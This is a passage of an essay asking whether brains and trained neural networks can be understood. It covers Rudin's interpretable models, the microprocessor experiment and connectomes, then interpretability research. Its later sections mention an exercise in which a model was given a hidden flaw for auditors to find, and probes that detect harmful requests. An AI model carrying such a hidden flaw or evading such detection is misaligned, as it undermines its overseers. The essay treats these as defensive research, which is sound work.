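The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that developers could usually use a model people can understand when the decision matters most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) objects to training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin argues that the explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead.

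COMPAS is one of her main examples. She describes a model with three rules, which predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- the person has more than three earlier offences

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida records that ProPublica had used, even though COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. The courts could have had an equally accurate model that anyone can read. The opacity of COMPAS is mostly the kind Burrell attributes to secrecy, because it comes from the company's refusal to publish its formula.

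Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is plausible for problems like predicting arrests, where chance plays such a large part that no model can do very well and added complexity can improve accuracy only a little.

Later comparisons support her about tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. An *additive model* calculates a separate score for each column and adds the scores, so people can graph how each column affects the answer. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds of model on 20 such data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

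Critics reply that this doesn't carry over to photographs, speech or text. A graph of how one pixel's brightness affects a diagnosis would be useless, because a pixel means nothing until it is combined with others, and learning how to combine them is most of what a neural network does. Rudin and her colleagues tried to answer this objection with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the beak, with parts of photographs it was trained on. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of similar design. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight changes to a photograph can make a network of this kind match parts that look nothing alike to people. Researchers have also trained language models to be easier to interpret, but so far this has made them somewhat less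 capable.

The critics' claim that some tasks have no accurate interpretable model is itself based on a failed search. For images and language, the search was fairly good, since researchers spent decades writing rules by hand before neural networks outperformed those rules. Its failure is decent evidence that nobody can supply such a model now, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Equally, Rudin's successes with criminal records don't show that an accurate interpretable model exists for photographs of moles.

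If the hospital did find an interpretable model, the model might still be less accurate than the network. If it were right 3 percentage points less often, it would mislabel about 300 more moles out of 10,000 a year. Assuming all errors were equally serious, the model would be worth using only if dermatologists who could see its reasons corrected at least 300 more errors a year than they would with the network. The hospital could test this by having dermatologists use both on the same old cases with known diagnoses.

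## What do failures to explain the brain show?

Neuroscientists have recorded from neurons for about a century and can explain some things well, but nobody can explain how a whole brain produces behaviour. People who think the brain is beyond our understanding often cite this long failure. How strongly it supports them depends on how often the same methods fail on systems that can be understood. Nobody designed the brain, so neuroscientists can't ask a designer what its parts are for, but some researchers have tried their methods on machines that engineers already understand.

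### The biologist and the radio

Yuri Lazebnik's half-joking paper *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) was an early version of this test. Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, followed his old mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He owned a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts, and he imagined his colleagues trying to repair it with the methods they used on cells.

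They would buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. Somebody would find that the music stops without a long, extendable metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find a graphite object that also seems essential, and show that some radios play perfectly well without the metal one. The two camps would argue until somebody discovered a switch that determines which object the radio needs. (Presumably they are aerials for different wavebands.)

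The biologists would end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. Lazebnik thinks this would let them fix a radio with a burnt-out part, because they could see the damage. The catalogue wouldn't help much if several adjustable parts were badly tuned, since that doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. An engineer could fix that radio because circuit diagrams use a standard language and give a value for each part, so she can calculate what the radio should do.

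Some of his colleagues said that cells are too complex for this approach. Lazebnik replied that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one, and that things seem less complex the better we understand them. The inside of his radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer. That is a good answer to people who mistake their own confusion for a property of the system. But engineers have an advantage because people built radios from circuit diagrams, and Lazebnik says his own radio is still broken partly because its diagram was lost.

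### Three games on a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the kind of experiment that Lazebnik had only imagined. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors, or tiny switches, are connected. Their simulation of the chip is accurate enough to run the original games.

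Jonas's project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, explains why he wanted such a test. Neuroscientists can't tell whether a method of analysis works until they have the right data, and they can't tell whether they have the right data until they have a method that works. They already know how the chip works, though. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, works out what it means, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this description.

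"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of a simulated chip. The simulation ran 1,000 clock steps a second, while a real console ran about 1.2 million, so ten seconds of a game took more than three hours to simulate.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after an injury to part of its brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

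| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

### Why there are no Donkey Kong transistors

Some transistors, when disabled, stopped only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might well conclude that she had found the cells for Donkey Kong, but the chip has no parts specific to that game. Its transistors do small general jobs that any program can use. Suppose one of them helps to carry a 1 from one digit to the next when the chip adds. If it is stuck, some sums come out wrong. A game will fail if it needs one of those sums before its first picture, and otherwise it will seem fine.

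Testing so few games makes the mistake easy. Imagine a transistor that a third of all games need, and pick three games at random. The probability that it stops exactly one of them is

3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9

So a part that thousands of games rely on has a 44 per cent chance of looking as though it belongs to one.

Damage to larger parts can give less misleading results. Another thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that somebody has hit with a hammer. All the computers that can't display video have a damaged video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how it works.

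### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording also tried to learn about the chip from its wiring and from recordings of its activity. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", the electrical pulse that a neuron fires.

| Method | What it found | What is really going on |
|---|---|---|
| sorting the transistors in one region by their connections | several types of transistor | there is one physical type, used in different positions |
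| measuring how a transistor's spikes vary with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | a few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | the five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| measuring how far 64 transistors spike together | pairs seem almost unrelated, yet the group is clearly coordinated | the same pattern occurs in brains, but here it comes from very simple interactions |
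| averaging the activity in a region | rhythms much like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| summarizing all the activity with six patterns | patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these results are partly right. The types found from the wiring, for example, correspond roughly to different jobs, such as storing a value or reversing a signal. With the last method, the researchers had the unusual advantage of being able to compare the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

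They also used *Granger causality*, a method that counts region A as influencing region B if adding A's past activity to B's own improves the prediction of B's future activity. On the chip, it correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect another store called the accumulator. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong, it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. False connections like this can easily appear. If a clock signal reaches A slightly before B, A's activity will help to predict B's even if A has no effect on B.

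### What one failed test is worth

The chip has an excellent explanation, but these methods did not find it. If they would miss an explanation of the brain just as easily, their failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

But this is one chip, and one failure in one trial only rules out, at the usual 95 per cent level, a miss rate below 0.05. The various methods don't count as separate trials, since whatever makes this chip hard for one of them may make it hard for the rest. So how far the result applies to brains depends mostly on whether brains are easier or harder to understand than the chip. Jonas and Kording give good reasons to think they are harder. The chip is much smaller, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment anyone can think of, while the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. But they grant that brains differ from processors in many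 ways, and some of the differences might make brains easier to understand. If areas of the brain are more specialized than areas of the chip, damaging a brain area may be more informative.

Another difference, more important to whether the brain can be understood, is that the chip's designers built it to have a simple description in terms of adders and gates. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can miss such a description, but not that the brain has one.

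People have still read too much into the result. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, said the conclusion was that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics, which the experiment didn't test. Jonas and Kording actually concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with "the approaches they are currently taking". *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can combine the field's results into a theory of the brain given how neuroscience is now organized. This is a claim about present practice, and a change of practice could make it false.

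The experiment should worry optimists too, because the methods produced results on the chip that looked like discoveries: rhythms, tuned transistors and game-specific parts. Some of what neuroscientists believe they have explained about the brain may be similarly misleading.

### Should the researchers have started with a theory?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, accept that the methods failed but blame the lack of a hypothesis. The "behaviour" in the chip study was ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They say an engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the figures move, how players score and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip contributes.

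They offer the barn owl as an example of how this can succeed. An owl can locate a mouse in the dark by sound. If its ears are 5 centimetres apart, a sound from one side reaches the nearer ear up to 0.15 milliseconds before the other. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain could use this delay. In his model, signals from the two ears enter a row of neurons from opposite ends, and each neuron fires only if both signals reach it at the same moment. If a sound comes from the left, the left ear's signal enters first, so the two signals meet nearer the right-hand end of the row. The position of the neuron that fires therefore shows where the sound came from.

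Neuroscientists later confirmed much of this account in barn owls. People can use it to work out, for instance, that delaying the sound to one ear should make the owl turn towards the wrong place. But analysing the task wasn't enough on its own, because gerbils have the same problem and, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, their brains solve it differently.

It is less clear that this approach would have worked on the chip. The rules of Space Invaders are in the program on the cartridge, and the same chip runs every other game. Someone could learn everything about how the aliens move without learning that the chip fetches and decodes instructions. A hypothesis about the chip itself would have been more useful. Jonas and Kording agree that if they hadn't known about adders, being told that chips contain them would have helped them search.

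Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that the chip experiment left out a powerful method: stimulating a small part and watching what comes out. By changing the voltages on one transistor, you would soon learn what it does. You could then do the same with a handful and discover the logic gates, and after that an adder. This seems likely to work, so the experiment probably makes neuroscience as a whole look worse than it is. The second step is much harder on a brain, though, because nobody knows which groups of neurons to treat as units. Benster grants that the brain may not have a hierarchy like the chip's.

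He also notes that damage tends to change an animal's behaviour subtly, whereas a chip either runs or crashes. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish, the effects varied widely. After they damaged an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

### Removing several parts at once

Removing one part at a time can make important parts look useless when they back each other up, but researchers can correct this weakness. Suppose either of two neurons, A or B, is enough to earn a player 100 points. Removing only one doesn't change the score, because the other is still enough. Neither neuron seems to matter, although removing both would leave the player with no points.

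The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, deals with this. You start with no parts, add them back in a random order, and record how much each one raises the score. Then you average each part's contribution over many orders. A adds 100 points when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after. Each happens half the time, so A's value is 50. B's value is also 50, and together they account for the whole score.

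Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Removing neurons one at a time suggested that neuron 0 hardly mattered, yet cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When they removed parts in many combinations, they found that neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

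The classic method missed the most important neuron even in a tiny network, and a better method found it. This is evidence that at least some of neuroscience's failures are due to its methods. But ranking parts by importance does not explain how the network works, and because the network evolved by trial and error, Fakhar and Hilgetag had no known explanation to check their ranking against. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, wants neuroscientists to test far more of their tools on artificial networks, because these networks resemble brains more than chips do and researchers can observe and alter every part. The tests would be most informative on networks built to work in a known way.

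### The worm's wiring diagram

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that our understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour was still "frustratingly incomplete". The failure to explain 302 mapped neurons does not prove that people can't understand the 86 billion in a human brain.

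The map leaves out a great deal, however. Consider two neurons that inhibit each other. Each would be active at a level of 1 on its own, and each loses w times the other's activity, though activity can't fall below zero:

x = max(0, 1 − wy)

y = max(0, 1 − wx)

If w is 0.5, both settle at two-thirds. If w is 2, any small difference between them grows until one stays at 1 and the other stays silent. Only the second circuit stores which neuron was ahead, yet the two circuits have identical wiring diagrams. The badly tuned parts in Lazebnik's radio pose the same difficulty.

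Jonas and Kording could simulate their chip from its wiring because they also knew exactly what each transistor does. Worm researchers in 1986 had no comparable knowledge of individual neurons. According to the commentary *In Silico* (2021), models built only on wiring may be severely limited, because the properties of individual cells and the chemicals that alter their activity can change what a circuit computes.

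Later measurements confirmed that this matters in the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time, recorded activity across the rest of the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some neurons influence others without a direct connection, by releasing chemicals that drift between cells. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. So people failed to explain the worm from its wiring map partly because the map lacked information they needed. That failure is poor evidence that they couldn't explain the worm if they had that information.

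### The fly and the mouse

In October 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The same set of papers included two models that performed surprisingly well using little information besides the wiring.

Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 of the fly's neurons and gave them all the same simple behaviour. Each adds up its inputs, whose effects fade over time, and fires if the total gets high enough. The team based the strength of each connection on the number of contacts between the two neurons, and used the chemical each neuron probably releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and that a real fly needs to start feeding. They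 also used it to predict which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and confirmed the predictions by switching on those neurons in living flies.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, with 64 types of cell. They took the connections from the map but didn't know the cells' properties, so they used machine learning to find values that let the network detect motion. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model successfully combined wiring with a hypothesis about the task, much as Krakauer and colleagues would have hoped, although biologists already knew most of the facts it matched.

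These results make the pessimistic reading of the worm less convincing, but they don't show that people understand the fly. Feeding and detecting motion are fairly direct responses, and Shiu's model leaves out the drifting chemicals that help make a hungry fly behave differently from a full one. A simulation of 125,000 neurons can also be as hard to follow as the brain it imitates. It helps people understand the brain when researchers use it to find a chain of neurons short enough to reason about, such as the one that links the taste of sugar to the movement of the mouth.

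Research on mammals is much further behind. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain. That volume contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections, and the team had recorded from some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected, even if they are in different layers or areas. This is a useful rule about wiring, but it doesn't explain how a mouse sees.

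### Understanding by leaving things out

All these models leave out most of what neurons do. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks this will always be so. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024; introduced in her précis for the Brains Blog), she argues that people can't know the brain in its full complexity, and that scientific knowledge of it always comes from simplifying it.

According to the *Call for Abstracts* from Philosophy and the Mind Sciences, which invited commentaries on the book, she starts from the view that the brain is extremely varied and always changing, and thinks experiments simplify it as much as mathematical models do. A neuroscientist might hold an animal's head still, show it the same pattern two hundred times, and average the responses. The average is easier to explain than any single response, but the brain may never have produced it.

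Chirimuuta warns mainly about what people conclude from such work. In Brain Inspired's interview *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she says that researchers describe perception as computation largely because it is a convenient simplification, and that this doesn't show that the brain itself is a computer. The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* (2026) describes a commentary by Hinrichs that applies a similar warning to therapy. Hinrichs tells researchers not to treat a simple measure of synchrony as the answer when the harder question is what happened in the session at that moment. Treating the chip's rhythms as the answer is a good example of the same mistake.

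If Chirimuuta means only that no account of the brain includes everything, she is right, but scientific accounts normally leave things out. Physicists, for example, leave out nearly everything about the molecules in Weinberg's glass of water. If understanding something required a complete account of it, we could not understand the radio or almost anything else.

Her argument is stronger if the details that neuroscientists leave out affect the behaviour they want to explain. Physicists can ignore single molecules because temperature and pressure follow their own laws. Nobody has shown that the brain has a simpler description that works as well for behaviour, and the heterogeneity Chirimuuta stresses is a reason to doubt that one exists. New Books Network's *M. Chirimuuta, "The Brain Abstracted"* adds that brains use very little energy compared with the data centres that run AI. This suggests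 that the biological details matter for efficiency, though not necessarily for behaviour.

Researchers can sometimes discover that they have simplified too much. Some fish sense objects by producing a weak electric field and detecting distortions in it. For years experimenters studied them by distorting the field around the whole fish. Then they tracked how the fish hunt and realized that prey distort only a small patch of the field. The fish treat a distortion all around them as a signal from another fish. When the experimenters distorted only a small patch, as prey do, they found a filtering system in the brain that the earlier experiments had missed. The first simplification was misleading, as Chirimuuta would expect, but the researchers replaced it with a better one.

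Researchers can test whether that keeps working, one behaviour at a time. For example, Shiu's model of feeding leaves out the chemical signals of hunger. Researchers could add a few of them and see whether the model then predicts how both hungry and well-fed flies respond to sugar. If every such addition worked for the flies used to fit it but failed for flies of another age or in another place, that would suggest that feeding has no simple description.

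## Is there a good argument that trained neural networks cannot be understood?

Neuroscientists can partly blame their failures on missing data, but people who study a trained neural network can read every weight, record every unit and repeat any experiment exactly. Even so, nobody can explain how a large language model arrives at most of its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability will probably not change this. They base their argument on an analogy with other complex systems, the size of the models, and the field's record.

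They don't claim that networks are completely unintelligible. They reject explanation part by part and want researchers to start from higher-level properties. The approach they favour, *representation engineering*, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher runs a model on many honest statements and many dishonest ones, and calculates

direction = average activity for honest statements − average activity for dishonest ones

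She can then measure how far the model's activity on a new text lies along this direction, or add some of the direction to the activity to make the model's answers more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that such methods have made models more honest and removed dangerous knowledge from them. Anyone who cites Hendrycks and Hiscott to show that nobody can understand AI therefore claims more than they do. But if their arguments work, they give reason to doubt that we can understand AI in the sense that requires knowing the mechanism.

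### Weather, brains and parking spaces

Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that AI models are complex systems too, so researchers should not start from the smallest parts.

This is a good reason not to explain a network weight by weight, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability seldom try to. They usually look for circuits, or for concepts spread over many neurons, which are more like weather fronts than molecules. Fronts are also parts of a mechanism, since cold air pushes under warm air and lifts it, causing rain. The analogy shows that the level of description matters, but not which level is right for a network.

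It doesn't show that a useful higher level exists either. Physicists can average over the molecules of a gas because the molecules are interchangeable, but Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that this doesn't work for neural networks. The weights of a network that recognises objects contain its knowledge of many kinds of object, and averaging them would lose most of that knowledge. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. We can explain other people by their beliefs and desires without knowing about their neurons, but he thinks artificial systems are poorly suited to this kind of explanation. If he is right, understanding networks from the top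 down is difficult too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that single components explain little. But removing an important part can have little effect because another part does the same job, as with the two neurons that could each earn a player 100 points.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's last comparison is with a driver who can't say why she chose one parking space over the next, because too many subconscious factors played a role. They infer that nobody is likely to spell out an AI's reasoning in full. But the driver has only her own impressions to go on. Someone who could send her back to the same car park a million times, changing only the shade or the width of a space, would learn a lot about her choice, and researchers can do this with a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that it is only an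 assumption that a network reasons in steps people can grasp, but denying it would also be an assumption.

### Can a paragraph explain a terabyte?

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph of text. If somebody could, they say, developers could probably have made the model far smaller.

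The claim that a large model has no short description is almost certainly right about the model's whole behaviour. Suppose a model can give the birth years of 100,000 people, and each year takes about six bits to specify if you already know roughly when the person lived. Together the years take about 600,000 bits, and a one-kilobyte description holds only about 8,000. Chaitin's bound means that nobody can prove a very large model has no short description, but nobody expects to find a formula for birth years.

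An explanation doesn't have to include everything the model has stored, though. A person can explain how to use a telephone directory without listing any of the numbers: find the name in alphabetical order and read the number next to it. Researchers might likewise explain how a model retrieves a birth year without listing the years, although the method may be much messier than alphabetical order.

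A kilobyte is also a very strict limit. Hendrycks and Hiscott chose it because they think researchers ideally want an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory. Nobody understands medicine that way. A thousand medical books of a million characters each would take up about a gigabyte, and doctors understand a great deal of medicine by remembering some of that material and looking up the rest.

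Most importantly, people often want to know why a network gave one answer. Demichelis (2024, in English 2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, distinguishes global interpretation, which covers how a model works in general, from local interpretation, which covers a single case, such as why a bank's model rejected one person's loan. A popular local method called LIME hides different parts of an input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It might show that a network called a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background. That explanation takes one sentence, and would even if the network were a thousand times larger, and anyone can test it by showing the network the same dog on grass.

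Some individual answers may have no short explanation either. If 1,000 features contributed equally to a rejected loan, a list of ten would account for only 1 per cent of the decision. LIME's inventors, whom Demichelis quotes, accept that no user could be expected to understand such a decision. This is a better argument for unintelligibility than the size of the file, but anyone who makes it has to show that the answers in question depend on that many features.

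Demichelis is himself a pessimist. He thinks there is no hope of completely explaining these systems, partly because naming things doesn't follow rules that anyone can state. He borrows an example from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in which a linguist hears the unknown word "gavagai" while someone points at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. Similarly, a network that has only seen wolves in snow may use "wolf" for the snow, but researchers can test this by showing it snow without a wolf. Some ambiguity will always remain, as it does between people who understand each other well, and Demichelis accepts that partial interpretations are possible.

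Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". The long failure of hand-written rules is fairly good evidence that no simple rules would work for every photograph. It doesn't show that nobody can find out why a network missed one pedestrian at dusk.

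### The rare cases that an explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any short account of a model will leave out its rare, difficult cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, 100 of them dangerous, and an account of it is right about 99 per cent of all its decisions. The account is wrong about the other 10,000, which could include all 100 dangerous ones. High average accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of safety. The doctor's standard for the mole network, nine correct predictions in ten, has the same weakness.

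This is their best point about compression, but it counts against higher-level methods too. A direction calculated from the average of many honest and dishonest statements may fail on an unusual lie. Researchers can also explain the rare cases themselves. The husky in the snow, for example, was one of the network's mistakes, and the explanation predicts which other photographs the network will get wrong.

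### Explanations that turned out to be illusions

The rest of their case is a list of disappointments from more than a decade of research. The original papers show that these were quite different kinds of failure.

Many researchers have used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows how much the network's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, so they did no better than guessing on new images.

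With a method called guided backpropagation, the map hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random values. A program that only finds edges, without any network, produced very similar pictures. People had seen the outline of a bird in these maps and thought it showed the network's reasons. They were mistaken, but their mistake doesn't show whether a correct explanation exists.

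Hendrycks and Hiscott present the result as a failure of saliency maps generally, but plain gradients and another method, GradCAM, passed the tests. Guided backpropagation failed, but even that may depend on the images used. If a picture contains only a bird, the method may outline the bird for both a trained network and a random one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

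Another illusion came from BERT, a language model made by Google. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the result depended on where the sentences came from:

| Source of the sentences | What most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| questions from the website Quora | questions about the meaning of songs |
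| Wikipedia passages | historical events, with the date at the start |
| online novels | people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Two people then judged whether sets of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything strongly. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, but they also found one for 82 per cent of *random directions*, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. They found one in only 14 per cent of the sets of sentences picked at random.

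Bolukbasi and colleagues traced much of the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and sentences from each source occupy their own region. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble one another, which can make a direction look meaningful when it isn't. The researchers also found some directions along which particular words steadily became more or less common, so they didn't conclude that BERT has no meaningful directions. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

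### A partial explanation of Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to select the right answer and then print the letter in front of it. A version a tenth of the size did slightly better than chance when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, but not when it had to give the letter. The team investigated only how the large model gets from the right answer to its letter.

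Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has one block of ordinary units and 64 *attention heads*, which copy information from one part of the text to another, for a total of 5,200 components. Their outputs add up to the final scores for A, B, C and D, so the team could calculate each component's direct contribution. Of these components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. The team then recorded the activity of these 45 on one question and inserted it while the model processed another, which recovered almost all of the model's performance on the first question.

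Some of the heads focus on the letter of the correct answer and raise its score. The researchers found evidence that these heads partly use a feature meaning "the nth item in a list". But the feature explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this gap and add that the work took months. The gap shows that the researchers missed something, but it doesn't show that what they missed can't be explained. The researchers' positive result also weakens the compression argument for this question, because fewer than 1 per cent of the components accounted for most of the final result. The time the work took matters more for anyone who hopes to repeat it for thousands of questions.

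### When sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler method

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the first network's activity as

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each a is the amount of that pattern the current text produces. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, in the hope that the few patterns left will match concepts people recognise.

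In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these patterns help to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to examples that people have labelled. The final test included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look dangerous.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. No single pattern from the autoencoder could separate even the training examples. About 20 patterns together could separate them but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

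So the information was in the network, and this autoencoder lost some of it. It is less clear whether the autoencoder also missed a concept. Smith and colleagues say the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many other concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. They gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards, but admitted that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

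Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test didn't measure what they wanted to know. He argued that even a perfect list of the network's concepts might not beat an ordinary probe on new examples. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he had lowered his expectations because of several failures, not only this one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, though they couldn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other things. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argued that testing every task at the same layer is unfair, because a concept may be easy to isolate at one layer but not at another.

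### How much the record proves

None of these results shows that an explanation is absent. In an example with invented numbers, the probability that no explanation exists starts at 0.2, and each search has a 0.9 chance of missing an explanation that exists and no chance of finding a false one. Even if all four results counted as independent failed searches, they would raise that probability only to 0.28. The searches weren't fully independent, since most of them assumed that the important concepts correspond to single units or directions.

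The list also covers only disappointments. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that no finding has stood the test of time, but some explanations of small networks have held up well.

Their practical conclusion is easier to defend. They want less money for mechanistic interpretability and more for other safety work, because the returns so far, mostly meaning practical benefits, have been "roughly nonexistent". A linear probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody can explain how the model recognises them. Even if every network has an explanation, they could be right about funding, because finding it might take too long or cost too much.

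### Amodei's bet

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is much more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he wrote that he would bet strongly on having a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that can diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

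He relies on research that used sparse autoencoders to identify more than 30 million features, or candidate concepts, in a medium-sized Claude model, and on work that traced some circuits linking such features. He also relies on an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The first team knew the answer, so the experiment's findings could be checked. But Marks, who worked on it, later said that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. The result therefore shows that people can find a planted flaw, but it is weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model to do so.

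Amodei himself thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million features would be at most 3 per cent of them. The rest may be harder to find, and the DeepMind results make it unclear how many of the 30 million are concepts the model really uses. Amodei also admits that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and that AI may advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up. Recent progress is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't justify much confidence about when it will succeed.

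He and his critics disagree less than they seem to. A scan that detects lying doesn't have to explain everything a model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI shows which areas of the brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think his analogy may support their own approach.

### Understanding the recipe

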